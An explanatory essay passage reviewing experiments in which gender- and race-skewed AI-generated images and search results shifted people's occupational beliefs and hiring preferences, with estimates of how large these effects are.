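According to the equation from Kay and colleagues' experiment with search results, one page of results moves a viewer's estimate of the share of women in a job by 7% of any change in the share shown. In Gupta and Brown's generated pictures of scientists, women were 30 to 47 percentage points short of their workforce share. A page with that skew would leave estimates 2 to 3 points lower than an accurate page would. For nurses, showing 96% women instead of the actual 87% would raise estimates by only about 0.6 points.

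In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested whether AI-generated pictures change people's judgements. They asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and about 85% of the results showed White men, although men of all races make up less than half of US financial managers. Participants looked at photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man about 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and about 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

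Six points is a noticeable change after brief exposure, and the judgement resembles the first stage of sorting applicants. But these pictures greatly exaggerated the skew in the workforce, so the experiment is evidence against inaccurate skew and doesn't show what accurate pictures would have done.

In *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms* (2022), Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio used jobs that most people know nothing about, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Some of the 395 participants saw search results in which about 90% of the people were men, and others saw an even mix. Those who saw mostly men were more likely to think of the job as a man's and to prefer a man when choosing whom to hire. The effect is probably smaller for familiar jobs such as nursing, because people have more than the pictures to go on. Still, like an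 employer who judges applicants by workforce shares, the participants made the mistake of inferring who should get a job from who seemed to do it.

In their 2024 study of online images, Guilbeault and colleagues had more than 400 people look up occupations using either Google Images or text from Google News. Those who searched for images came away with stronger gender associations. In their 2025 study, they ran a similar experiment about age with 459 people. Looking up pictures of occupations strengthened the belief that women in a job are younger than the men and shifted participants' views of whom to hire in the same direction. The US workforce has no such systematic age gap, so an auditor who checked only the share of women in the pictures would have missed the error that influenced viewers.

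None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether pictures change the careers they choose, and Kay and colleagues found only a small change in beliefs. A designer whose recruitment leaflet shows a higher share of male nurses than the profession has is therefore relying on a plausible but small effect. Showing the actual mix in a report on the profession carries little risk. An employer choosing among applicants has no comparable reason to match the gender mix in either the leaflet or the report.
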